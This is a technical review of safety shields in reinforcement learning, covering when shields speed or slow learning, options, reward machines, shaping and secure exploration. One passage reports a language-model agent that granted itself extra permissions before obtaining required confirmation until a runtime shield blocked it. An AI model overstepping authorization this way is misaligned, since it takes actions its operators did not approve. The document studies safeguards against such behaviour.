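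For a sparse-reward task, the time to the first success and the share of episodes that reach the goal are more informative than the average return. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied learners that work from a fixed dataset instead of exploring. Shielded learners needed less data to reach a given level of performance, and the gap mostly closed when the dataset was large. But with small datasets, the shielded policies often earned just above zero because they avoided the unsafe states, which carried negative rewards, without reaching the goal. Their returns were higher than those of the unshielded policies even though they had not solved the task.

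### Robots and language models

Haas-Heger's work on the robotic hand shows why faster learning would be valuable outside grid worlds. In simulation, a hand with four fingers and 12 joints learned to rotate a ball using PPO without a shield, which took 240,000 episodes, or about nine days of simulated time. The reward was the speed of rotation at each step, so the agent got frequent feedback. Learning to turn arbitrary objects in any direction would probably take much longer, and a real hand would also have to pick up the object after every drop.

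The thesis describes a shield for this hand but reports no results for it. The shield predicts how a small change in the joints will affect the contact forces, then makes the smallest correction that keeps enough fingers in firm contact. To let the hand change its grip, the shield exempts some fingers from this requirement as long as the remaining contacts can hold the object.

More recent experiments have applied shields to language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026), the task is to make a change to a live computer system after obtaining confirmation. Each attempt to read the confirmation succeeds with probability 0.5, and any call misfires with probability 0.12. The episode ends after ten executed calls. The shield is built from the logs of a simple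 scripted agent. When it blocks a call, the language model must propose another.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, the shield raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. The model tended to give itself more permissions before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked this, the model went back and got the confirmation. Ending the task at the first unsafe proposal would have prevented this recovery. The shielded model also benefits because blocked proposals don't count towards the ten-call limit. Smaller models relied heavily on the shield, with 31 to 47 blocked proposals for every 100 executed calls, compared with about 6 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

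*MENTOR* (2026) applies action masking inside the language model. A language model writes a tool call piece by piece, choosing each piece according to its probability. MENTOR tracks the task's steps to work out which calls would be unsafe and which would make progress. It rules out a tool's name only if every call to that tool would be unsafe. Otherwise, it lets the model write the name and masks only the pieces that would complete an unsafe value, such as the wrong class of train ticket.

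These experiments did not measure learning speed. They applied shields to language models that were performing tasks. If the 3-billion-parameter model were training with a reward only for completed tasks, the shield would initially give it about 12 times as many rewarded episodes. The experiments did not test whether it would then learn faster or simply rely on the shield to correct it.

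## When does a shield make no difference or slow learning down?

A shield speeds up learning only if failures were keeping the agent from the reward. The agent must also be able to reach the reward within the step limit under the shield's rules. Several experiments include tasks where one of these conditions does not hold.

### When failure is not the main obstacle

In Evade, a task from Carr and colleagues, a faster robot chases the agent across a grid. The agent can see only two cells in each direction, but it can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. A shield raised the success rate of random play only from about 1% to 8%. After training, agents with a shield did slightly better than agents without one.

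The shield rules out collisions and dead ends, so the other 92% of the shielded random episodes must have ended at the limit of 350 steps. Running out of time earns no reward, just like being caught. At this rate, an agent that kept acting at random would need at least 4,000 steps per success, so it would reach the door at most 25 times in a training run of 100,000 steps.

Carr and colleagues give two reasons why the shield made so little difference. First, it often blocks nothing, and when it does block a move, the agent usually has an equally good alternative. In one episode, the shield blocks south at step 9, and the agent goes east, which is just as useful. At step 25 it blocks both south and east, so the agent scans the grid, which narrows down the possible states. Second, many of the blocked moves were very unlikely to cause a collision. An unshielded agent can usually make them without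 colliding, so its average reward is similar to a shielded agent's.

Small risks may also explain why the shield helped random agents much more than trained ones. Suppose each step without a shield carries a 0.7% risk of being caught. An agent that wanders for 300 steps survives about 12% of the time, so a shield improves its chance of survival roughly eightfold. A trained agent that reaches the door in 20 steps survives 87% of the time, so a shield can multiply its success rate by at most 1.15.

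A shield can also enforce rules that have little to do with the reward. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested DQN with several shields on a mine pump control task. DQN converged much faster with shields that strictly enforced the rule "if the water is high, run the pump at the next step". It converged slowly with a shield that did not strictly enforce this rule, as it did without a shield. In the game Seaquest, however, every shield sped up learning, including a suboptimal one.

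### When the safe route takes longer than the episode

In Refuel, a rover has to reach the opposite corner of a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. Its moves have uncertain effects, so reaching the corner on one charge depends partly on luck. The shield makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could drift too far from a charging station, so it may need several attempts to reach the goal.

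Carr and colleagues trained agents on this task with different episode lengths. When episodes were very short, the shielded agent never reached the goal. The unshielded agent risked running out of fuel and in many episodes arrived in under 13 steps, so it earned more reward even though it violated the safety specification. The difference shrank as episodes got longer, because the shielded agent had more chances for its moves to turn out well.

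Suppose, with invented figures, that the gambling rover arrives within 13 steps in 60% of episodes and otherwise runs out of energy. The shielded rover makes 15-step attempts, each of which succeeds with probability 30% and otherwise ends back at the charging station.

| Step limit | Gambling rover reaches the goal | Shielded rover reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 60% | 0% |
| 15 | 60% | 30% |
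| 30 | 60% | 51% |
| 45 | 60% | 66% |
| 90 | 60% | 88% |

The problem in the first row is worse when the reward is sparse. A shielded learner that never arrives in time never receives a reward, so it can't learn to take a faster route.

### The cost of longer episodes

Longer episodes use more steps and more computing time. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) measured both in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, using seven tasks and 30 runs per task and method. They trained PPO on six tasks and DQN on the other, for 100,000 to 500,000 steps. Their method started without a model, so it learned the shield from the agent's experience and kept rebuilding it during training.

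Shielded learners usually needed about as many episodes as ordinary ones to reach a given level of performance, and sometimes needed fewer. They also usually needed about as many steps, but they needed more on the GridWorld and SideWalk tasks. They usually took much longer to run. The table gives the total running time and the average reward of the best policy from each run.

| Task | Time, no shield | Time, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield |
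|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | 3 min | 76 min | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| SideWalk | 13 min | 107 min | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| CliffWalk | 6 min | 14 min | −69 | −66 |
| Taxi | 6 min | 10 min | −148 | −93 |
| WaterTank | 31 min | 101 min | 919 | 922 |
| SelfDrivingCar | 14 min | 168 min | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| CarRacing | 128 min | 209 min | 376 | 622 |

The shield lowered the final reward on GridWorld, where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding a robot that moves at random, and on SideWalk, where it must reach a goal while staying off the road. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield blocked some useful moves on these tasks because it generalises from past failures to situations that look similar. But the shield raised the reward on CliffWalk and Taxi, where the agent must also reach particular places.

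Most of the extra running time went into constructing the shield, so these figures are weak evidence about shields that are ready before training starts. Carr and colleagues needed less than three minutes to compute each of theirs. On larger problems, computing a shield in advance can also take a long time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* reports a computation of about five and a half hours for a Pac-Man board of 27 by 25 cells with four ghosts, followed by only 300 training games. The shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the player never won a game with or without it. On a small board with one ghost, the computation took ten minutes, and the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%.

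Measuring training in episodes can make a shield look better than it is, as on the ten-step bridge. In Obstacle, episodes with random actions last about four times as long with the shield. Carr and colleagues trained REINFORCE for a fixed number of episodes, so the shielded version had about four times as much data on this task early in training. They trained their other algorithms for a fixed number of steps, which avoids the problem.

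The Pac-Man paper claims in its abstract that shielded learning needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes", and the same caution applies to that claim. Counting episodes can still be the right measure if restarting takes most of the effort, for example when someone has to pick up an object every time a robot drops it.

### When the shield is too strict

A strict shield can block the only route to the reward. Whether it does depends on how the designer sets the risk threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* defines the threshold relative to the safest action available. Let v(a) be the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking action a, and let v* be the smallest of these values in the current state. The shield allows an action if

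δ · v(a) ≤ v*

A higher δ makes this shield stricter. With δ = 0 it blocks nothing, and with δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions. In Pranger and Könighofer's definition, a lower δ makes the shield stricter.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road to reach its only reward. Crossing carries a 2% risk, and waiting on the pavement 0.1%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 0.1% / 0.5 = 0.2%, so the robot can never cross. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 2% and the robot may cross.

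If waiting carries no risk, v* is 0 and the shield blocks the crossing for every δ above 0. Lowering δ then makes no difference until it reaches 0, when the shield blocks nothing. A fixed limit on the risk, such as the one Pranger and Könighofer use, avoids this problem.

The Pac-Man paper also considers a fixed limit on risk that would hold however badly the agent acts later. To guarantee this, the shield has to calculate each action's risk as if the agent will make the worst possible decisions afterward. On the invented ten-step bridge, the worst later decision is to step off the side, so even a move forward from the start has a risk of 100%, and the shield would block every action. The paper warns that this kind of shield can be too restrictive or leave the agent with no permitted action.

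The paper suggests lowering δ slightly when the agent stops making progress and restoring it once progress resumes. This can work in Pac-Man, where every dot earns 10 points. But if the only reward is at the goal, the agent's score shows no progress before its first success, so this rule would keep weakening the shield and might eventually remove it.

A weaker shield also brings back some of the risk that made the reward hard to reach, and on a long route even a small risk at each step makes most attempts fail. Relaxing the threshold does much less harm when the danger is confined to one place. The robot loses only 2% of its attempts at the road if it crosses once, although the same threshold would also let it cross back and forth.

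Heck and colleagues propose shields that account for risk over the whole task. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching that point. Once a choice would push the total over the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions.

This shield never blocks a policy that meets the total limit, but it may allow policies that exceed it. In the coin-toss example from the first section, it lets the agent take the fatal action in both rooms, because each room accounts for only half of the possible outcomes. The paper's pessimistic shield prevents this by assuming the worst about the paths the agent did not take, but in experiments it allowed the same actions as a strict shield.

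A shield may also be too strict because its designer has little data. The shields in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* are designed for the worst case wherever the data leaves uncertainty. With few samples, agents earned less reward than they could have while staying much safer than the specification required, and the gap narrowed with more data. Updating a shield during training can also lower reward temporarily. This happened in three environments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and reward recovered as the policy adapted.

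A strict threshold does no harm if it leaves a good route open, as both thresholds did in Pranger and Könighofer's slippery cliff task.

### When standing still is safe

If nothing else in the environment moves, an agent remains safe by staying where it is, so the minimum-interference requirement from the first section forbids an avoid shield from blocking the wait action.

A post-shield can also make the agent wait. Pranger and Könighofer mention doing nothing and braking as simple replacements for an unsafe action. With such a replacement, an agent that keeps choosing the same unsafe action gets stuck, as some did with Haas-Heger's simple shield.

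Whether a learner settles on waiting depends on the rewards. If every reward before the goal is 0, waiting looks no better than exploring. If the rewards penalise energy spent on moving, waiting is the best behaviour the learner knows until it first reaches the goal. This is how PPO learned to do nothing in MountainCar. An avoid shield would not have helped there, because the task has no failures to block. In Avoid, the penalty for waiting is the same as for moving, so the shield was enough to remove the advantage of hiding.

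A reach-avoid shield allows waiting too, but Carr and colleagues note that a shield can enforce a step limit. On the toy grid with its 50-step limit, such a shield would let an agent in B1 wander until five steps remained and then force it east at every step. Every episode would end with a reward, although the shield would sometimes solve the task for the agent. The learner would also need to see how many steps remain. The shield can guarantee the reward only if some policy is certain to reach the goal in time, which seems unlikely in Refuel with a limit of 13 steps.

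### Checks before training

A few tests in a simulator can help predict whether a shield will speed up a given task:

- Run a random agent without the shield and record how its episodes end. If most of them reach the step limit with the goal still reachable, the shield has little to prevent.
- Run the random agent with the shield. If it still almost never reaches the goal, as in Evade, it needs longer episodes or some guidance towards the reward.
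- Find the fastest route that the shield allows. If there is none, the shield is too strict, and if the route barely fits within the step limit, the episodes are too short.
- Calculate what the agent would earn by doing nothing. If early attempts to reach the goal earn less, the learner may settle on waiting.
- Do a short training run with and without the shield, compare the results after equal numbers of steps, and add the time needed to build the shield.

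## What must be added when the task is long even for a safe agent?

A reach-avoid shield keeps the goal reachable, but the agent still has to find its way there. Carr and colleagues proved that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 if its policy is fair, meaning it never permanently stops trying any allowed action in a state it keeps revisiting.

When the agent can see its exact state, it eventually reaches the goal. If it never did, it would visit some states infinitely often, because there are only finitely many. It would take every allowed action in those states infinitely often, so it would also keep visiting every state to which those actions can lead. Some chain of such steps leads to the goal, so the agent would reach it, which is a contradiction.

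This argument doesn't limit how long the agent takes to reach the goal. If the goal is never more than D steps away, and the agent takes each step of the route with probability at least p, it arrives within any D steps with probability at least pᴰ. The average wait is at most D / pᴰ steps. On the toy grid, D is 5 and p is 1/3, so the upper bound is 1,215 steps, although the actual average is 41. For a 50-step route with the same p, the upper bound is about 4 × 10²⁵ steps.

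Most tasks are much easier than this worst case. A shielded random agent crosses a bridge of 500 positions in about 250,000 steps. But on the lock that sends the agent back to the start, the shield has nothing to block, and the wait for a reward doubles with each step added to the lock.

A learner can also stop being fair during training. If its probability of taking some action is 1/n² on the nth visit to a state, it takes that action there less than twice on average, however long it runs.

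### Fewer and longer decisions

One remedy is to let the agent choose among options, so that a long route takes only a few decisions. The shield then has to judge a whole option before it starts. Ascari and colleagues do this with a method called Probabilistic Option Shielding. A small logic program first gives each single step a probability of being safe, using sensors for the four neighbouring cells. The safety of an option o that starts in state s and lasts T steps is the expected product of these probabilities:

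P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … × P(safe | s_T−1, a_T−1) ]

The expectation averages over all the ways the option can unfold. If an option always takes three steps, with safeties of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, its safety is their product, 0.72. Multiplying them assumes that, once the path is fixed, whether one step is safe doesn't affect whether the others are.

The same quantity can be written recursively. If β(s′) is the probability that the option ends when it reaches s′, then

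P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o) ) ]

Ascari and colleagues proved that this equation has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. Solving it directly would require a model of how the environment moves from s to s′. Their method instead trains a safety critic, a table or neural network that estimates the safety of each option in each state. After every step, the method moves the critic's estimate towards the value of the bracketed expression, using the critic's current estimate for s′.

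This works like the Q-learning update, but the logic program supplies a number at every step, so the critic can learn before the agent ever reaches the goal. The safety of an option also doesn't depend on how often the agent chooses it. A designer can therefore train the critic in advance, on data from any policy, or train it alongside the agent.

The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option, Π(o | s), by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results:

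Π⁺(o | s) = P(safe | s, o) Π(o | s) / Σ P(safe | s, o′) Π(o′ | s)

A shielded agent that is indifferent between four options with safeties of 1, 1, 0.72 and 0.02 will choose the last one less than 1% of the time. But the shield only reweights the agent's preferences. If the agent gives that dangerous option a probability of 99% and a perfectly safe one the remaining 1%, it will still choose the dangerous option 66% of the time. The critic also assesses safety only up to the end of the option, so an option that ends safely at a crossing with no safe way onwards still gets a safety of 1.

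### What the options contributed

Ascari and colleagues tested the method with PPO on two maps in LogiCity, a simulated city. The agent has four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether it is school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. They trained every method for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

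| | Large map | Stochastic map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid size | 43 × 43 | 23 × 23 |
| Step limit | 800 | 250 |
| Dangers | 8 pedestrians and a military zone | 3 pedestrians |
| Chance that the last move repeats itself | none | 30% |

On the stochastic map, every method learned a nearly optimal policy, so they differed mainly in safety. Compared with a shield that evaluated single steps, option shielding reduced violations by 98% with a pretrained critic and by 75% with a critic that learned during training. The 75% figure is the fairer comparison because pretraining takes additional data.

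The large map separates the effect of the options from that of the shield.

| Large map | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Never solved the task | Few violations, never solved the task |
| Options | Solved the task with many violations | Solved the task with few violations |

Options helped the agent find the goal even without a shield, but shielding single steps did not. The shield instead made the search safer. With a pretrained critic, the shielded agents committed almost no violations. With a critic that learned during training, they committed 87% fewer than unshielded agents with options. Plain PPO on single steps also committed few violations, which suggests that it missed the goal for some reason other than early failure.

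Options matter so much here because an agent taking random single steps rarely reaches a distant reward, as a rough calculation shows. Agents that solved the large map earned a discounted return of about 0.61, which corresponds to a trip of roughly 100 steps. In a hypothetical corridor of 100 cells, an agent that moves forward or back at random reaches the end within 800 steps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes. A training run of 500,000 steps contains only 625 episodes of that length, so the agent may well never see a reward. If each decision moves it ten cells instead of one, it reaches the end within 800 steps in about half of its episodes.

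Penalties for violations removed this advantage. Ascari and colleagues tried six penalties between 0.1 and 1 on agents with options, and the return on the large map was 0.000 every time. As in Avoid, an agent can do better by giving up than by trying. With a penalty of 0.1 and a reward worth 0.6, the expected return from trying is negative if fewer than one in seven of the attempts that end in arrival or violation succeed.

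A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training to keep violations below a limit. When the penalty adjusted slowly, the agents solved the task but committed more than 800 violations per run. Faster adjustment reduced violations to between 200 and 350, but the agents earned no reward at three of the four limits tested.

However, the designers supplied the options, and stopping only at intersections already encodes a lot about how to get around a city. The experiments therefore don't show how an agent could discover useful options by itself. On both maps, the start and goal were fixed, the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

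### Rewards for each stage

Another approach is to reward the agent before it reaches the goal. If the task has stages in a set order, the right reward depends on what the agent has already done. For example, reaching a locked door is useful only if the agent has the key. A reward machine tracks this progress using a finite set of states for the stages, a rule for which events move it from one state to the next, and a reward for each transition. The learner sees both the machine's state and the environment's, so the two together form an ordinary Markov decision process.

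A shield can run alongside a reward machine. Alechina and Logan point out that the two are the same kind of automaton, except that a shield outputs sets of safe actions instead of rewards. For example, a robot might have to fetch a key, open a door and leave through an exit, in a building with several pits. A one-way chute leads from the robot's starting point down to the locked door.

| Stage | Next event | Reward for the event | Actions the shield blocks |
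|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Robot picks up the key | 0.1 | Steps into a pit, entering the chute |
| Has the key | Robot opens the door | 0.1 | Steps into a pit |
| Door open | Robot reaches the exit | 1 | Steps into a pit |

Each step then runs as follows.

1. The shield looks up the robot's position and the current stage, and outputs the allowed actions.
2. The robot chooses one of them and carries it out.
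3. A detector reports any event, such as "the robot has the key".
4. The reward machine gives the reward for that event and moves to the next stage.

The chute is a dead end only for a robot without the key, so the shield has to search over pairs of positions and stages. An avoid shield would allow the chute at every stage, because the robot is safe at the bottom. The temporal logic that Alechina and Logan use for safety rules contains "always" and "next" but not "eventually", so it can't express the requirement that the robot get out. The reward machine also prevents the robot from earning more reward by dropping the key and picking it up again, because the machine has already left the first stage.

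Stage rewards and shields remove different obstacles. Suppose that, instead of the building, the robot faces three of the invented ten-step bridges in a row, leading to the key, the door and the exit, and cannot go back over a bridge it has crossed. Without a shield or stage rewards, a random agent completes all three about once in 7 × 10¹⁶ episodes. With stage rewards alone, a learner that masters each bridge after crossing it once needs about 1.2 million episodes. With a shield alone, a random agent reaches the exit in 330 steps on average.

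A shield doesn't help in the 20-step lock, where a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. Adding a reward after ten correct choices cuts the search from about 2.1 million steps to about 14,000, if the agent learns those ten choices perfectly after one success.

### Tests of reward machines

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) tested a three-state machine on a MiniGrid task in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door. They trained PPO with and without the machine for 500,000 steps, with five runs for each grid size. The table gives the average reward, which is close to 1 for a quick success and 0 for a failure.

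| Grid size | PPO alone | PPO with reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The averages and their spread suggest that each run of plain PPO either solved the task or failed completely. Only one of the five runs seems to have succeeded on the largest grid, and only one on the smallest, so luck played a large part. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the machine both rewards the agent for finding the key and shows it which stage it has reached. There was no shield, and nothing in this task could kill the agent.

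Stage rewards can also lead an agent to stop halfway. In a second test by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, a cart had to balance a pole while moving first to region A and then to region B. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 points per step and never moved on to B. The researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the wrong side for 300 steps in a row. All ten training runs then reached about 3,000 points, whereas some runs without this rule had stayed at around 800. A one-time reward for reaching A would also have removed the incentive to stay there.

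A reward machine doesn't necessarily make rewards less sparse. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) use reward machines generated automatically from temporal logic, which give a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 before that. Such a machine shows the learner which stage it is in but gives no reward for reaching intermediate stages.

One solution is to train the agent on short tasks first, such as reaching a button or a cylinder. For a new task, a planner works through the task's state machine and selects a combination of these skills for each stage. The agent can then follow an instruction such as "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region" without further training. The proof that this works assumes a deterministic environment in which the required goals are reachable.

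### Rewards for getting closer

When a task has no clear stages, designers often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal. Carr and colleagues tried this on their six partially observable tasks. The extra reward depended on the distance to the target in most tasks, and on the distance to the other robot in Intercept. They trained REINFORCE on the shaped rewards but evaluated it on the original ones.

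On average across the tasks, shaped rewards sped up learning in the first 1,000 episodes, but final performance could be worse than with the original rewards. The shaped rewards also seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Adding a shield raised the return whether or not the rewards were shaped.

Shaping can spoil the final policy. In one example, a robot stands two cells west of its goal with a wall in between, and the way round is four cells north, two east and four south. The reward at each step is minus the remaining distance to the goal, plus 1 on arrival. With γ = 0.9, the detour has a return of about −23, because the robot first has to move further away, while waiting at the wall forever has a return of −20. A shield would not correct this, since waiting is safe and leaves the goal reachable.

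Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds to each reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, the terms in the discounted bonuses cancel except for the first and last. If Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. In the example, the detour and endless waiting both earn a total bonus of 2, so they differ only in real reward, which is higher for the detour.

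The bonus can still lead the learner the wrong way at first, because it is based on straight-line distance, which ignores the wall. A designer who already has a model for the reach-avoid shield could use that model to count steps along permitted routes instead. Carr and colleagues suggest model-based distances to the target as future work.

### Corrections that make progress

The shield can also delay a long task if its corrections repeatedly send the agent back. This is a risk with model predictive shielding, which Bastani (2019) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The method switches between a learned policy and a backup policy. Before each action, the method simulates whether the backup could still bring the agent to a safe stop afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. The backup typically does something like brake, which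 keeps the agent safe but doesn't bring it closer to the goal.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the simple backup with a planner. When the learned policy proposes an unsafe action, the planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

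where R is the reward, Q is the learner's own value estimate, and the plan may pass only through states from which the simple backup could still save the agent. The agent takes the first action of the plan. If the planner finds nothing, the simple backup takes over as before. The learner trains on the planner's actions and also receives a penalty for each unsafe proposal.

The comparison of the two methods used 13 tasks, a planning horizon of five steps and five random seeds. In the hardest tasks, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls, each with a small opening. The table shows results for an agent that can accelerate in any direction.

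| Task | Interventions per episode, simple backup | Interventions per episode, planner | Final return, simple backup | Final return, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

Each time the agent tried to enter the opening in a thick wall, the simple backup pushed it back out. By the end of training, most of these agents still couldn't get past the first wall. With the planner, the agents learned to get through and needed fewer corrections as training went on. Banerjee and colleagues report that, over the eight tasks with moving objects, interventions averaged 24.7 per episode with the planner and 124.1 with the simple backup, but their figures for the individual tasks average about 21 and 90. By either set of figures, the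 planner reduced interventions by at least three-quarters.

They also proved that, with enough search, the reward lost through corrections is at most of the order of γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon. This bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, but slowly if γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, halving it takes 69 more steps of planning, and the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the number of steps. The planner took about 0.4 seconds per correction, and it needs a perfect, deterministic model of the environment.

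The agents in these tests received a negative reward for every step away from the goal. If the only reward were at the goal, a five-step plan would usually contain no reward, and before the first success Q would be no use to the planner either. Planned corrections would then keep the shield from wasting progress, but they wouldn't help the agent find the goal for the first time.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) applies a similar idea to grid worlds. It notes that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot stuck and unable to finish its task. The paper's shield intervenes as soon as the robot's current policy could become unsafe within the next N steps. It copies the learned values for the surrounding states, updates the copy with simulated steps that use only safe actions, and has the robot act on the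 updated values. Even a small N could be enough to find the best path around an obstacle that was not there during training. Because the copied values come from earlier training, the method suits a robot that has already learned the way to the goal and then finds it blocked.

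## Where does a shield come from when there is no model of the environment?

Designers computed most shields in the previous sections from a model of the environment. Without one, they have to train the shield to recognize dangerous actions from experience, which must include failures. A learned shield therefore protects the agent least in the first episodes, when the agent has not yet found the reward and most needs protection.

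An agent can avoid every failure from the first step only if it has some prior knowledge. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020), the agent may take an action only if it knows every state that could follow. The paper assumes a known minimum probability for any possible transition, so that a limited number of tries reveals all the possible outcomes. If the minimum is 5%, the agent needs 90 tries to see a given outcome with 99% confidence. At 1%, it needs 459. It can't make these tries where a bad outcome would be fatal, so it has to practise somewhere harmless where the action works in the same way.

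### Failures come early and often

The other methods in this section accept some failures and try to learn from them quickly. Learning from failure is often easier than learning from success. On the invented ten-step bridge, a random agent falls about once every two steps but reaches the goal only once every 827,000 steps. The signal from a fall also has to pass back only to the move immediately before it, while the value of the goal has to pass back along all ten positions.

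An agent that remembers its fatal moves falls at most 20 times on this bridge, so it reaches the goal by its 21st episode. Each episode takes at most 110 steps on average, so the first success takes at most 2,310 steps on average.

Dead ends are harder to learn than falls like these because the failure may come long after the fatal step and the learner needs more evidence about each state. A state is a dead end only if every action in it fails, while one working action is enough to show that the goal is still reachable.

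### Capping the risk of a dead end

Fatemi and colleagues designed a method for learning about dead ends during exploration. They assume that the agent receives a signal when it fails, but not when it enters a dead end. Two of the same researchers give the details in a patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020). They define an environment as having the bridge effect if, for every number of steps N above 1, a random agent is less likely to reach a positive reward in N steps than to enter a dead end.

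The method requires exploration to be secure, which means that if action a in state s leads to a dead end with probability d, the agent may choose it with probability at most 1 − d. For example, the agent may choose an action with an 80% risk of a dead end at most 20% of the time, and it may never choose one that is certain to lead to a dead end.

Since the agent doesn't know d, it learns a second value function, q_e, alongside the ordinary one. The reward for this function is −1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. Once learned, −q_e(s, a) is the lowest probability of failure that any later behaviour can achieve after action a. Pranger and Könighofer compute the same risk from a model. The exploration policy η then has to satisfy

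η(s, a) ≤ 1 + q_e(s, a)

This cap makes exploration secure because a dead end has a value of −1. If an action leads to a dead end with probability d, that outcome contributes −d to the action's value, and the other outcomes contribute at most 0. The action's value is therefore at most −d, and the cap is at most 1 − d.

The simplest policy of this kind is the secure random walk, which chooses actions in proportion to their caps:

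η(s, a) = (1 + q_e(s, a)) / Σ (1 + q_e(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. If every action has a value of −1, the agent chooses uniformly. All estimates start at 0, so the agent begins by exploring at random. In some states no policy can respect the caps. For example, if each of four actions carries a 90% risk, the caps add up to only 40%, but the agent still has to choose something.

### How the cap develops

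On the toy grid from the first section, suppose the secure random walk has a learning rate of 1 and always enters the ice from B1. It learns from its first fall that one action in C5 is fatal, and then avoids that action. By the fourth fall it has tried all four actions there and learned that C5 is a dead end. It needs four more falls to learn the same about C4, and four for each of the remaining cells. The agent stops stepping south from B1 only after the 21st fall.

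The method never learns to avoid the closet, where the agent is stuck but doesn't fail. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri assume that the agent can reach the end of an episode from every state, which isn't true in the closet unless hitting the step limit counts as an end. A cap learned this way therefore works like an avoid shield and doesn't protect against dead ends where the agent never fails.

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), which applies the theory to medical treatment, calculates how much protection the cap gives before learning is complete. If the estimated value of dead ends has only reached −c instead of −1, the guaranteed cap on an action is

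1 − c · d

At the start of training, c is 0 and the cap allows everything. When c reaches 0.5, the agent may still choose an action that is certain to be fatal half the time.

Even a nearly correct estimate leaves some risk. If the agent on the ten-step bridge estimates the fatal side moves at −0.99 and the other moves at 0, it falls on about 1% of its steps. At that rate, it would survive a 110-step crossing about a third of the time. A designer can avoid this by removing every action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, which turns the cap into a shield.

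Such a threshold works for long falls because the second value function is not discounted. With γ = 0.99, a dead end 500 steps before the failure would have a value close to 0. Without discounting, its value is −1 however long the fall takes. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri proved that the length of the fall does not affect the gap between this value and the value of an action that might still avoid the dead end.

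### Tests on a bridge

In the bridge task, any step off the bridge starts a fall of random length. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri first trained Q-learning with three ordinary exploration methods on bridges of length 11, 13 and 15:

- ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1
- Boltzmann exploration, which favours actions with higher estimated values
- Count-based exploration, which favours actions that the agent has rarely tried

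They report that ordinary Q-learning can need millions of episodes to find a reasonable policy. With secure exploration, the agent learned to cross a bridge of length 25 in fewer than 3,000 episodes.

Counting episodes rather than steps favours the secure agent, whose episodes may last longer because it falls less often. But even if its episodes were 55 times as long, as with the shield on the invented ten-step bridge, 3,000 of them would contain only as many steps as 165,000 ordinary episodes, so the advantage would still be large.

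Count-based exploration probably did poorly because a fall leads through states the agent has rarely seen, so the method treats them as worth exploring. The secure random walk directs the agent away from these states.

The experiments on the bridge of length 11 also varied how often the agent explored securely instead of taking the action with the highest estimated reward. The agent learned fastest when it always explored securely. Q-learning can still learn the best policy from such data because it is off-policy. The patent application gives a proof that Q-learning converges if the exploration is secure and keeps visiting every state that is not a dead end.

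Fatemi and colleagues also extended the method to neural networks and compared it with standard methods on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

### A table of past mistakes

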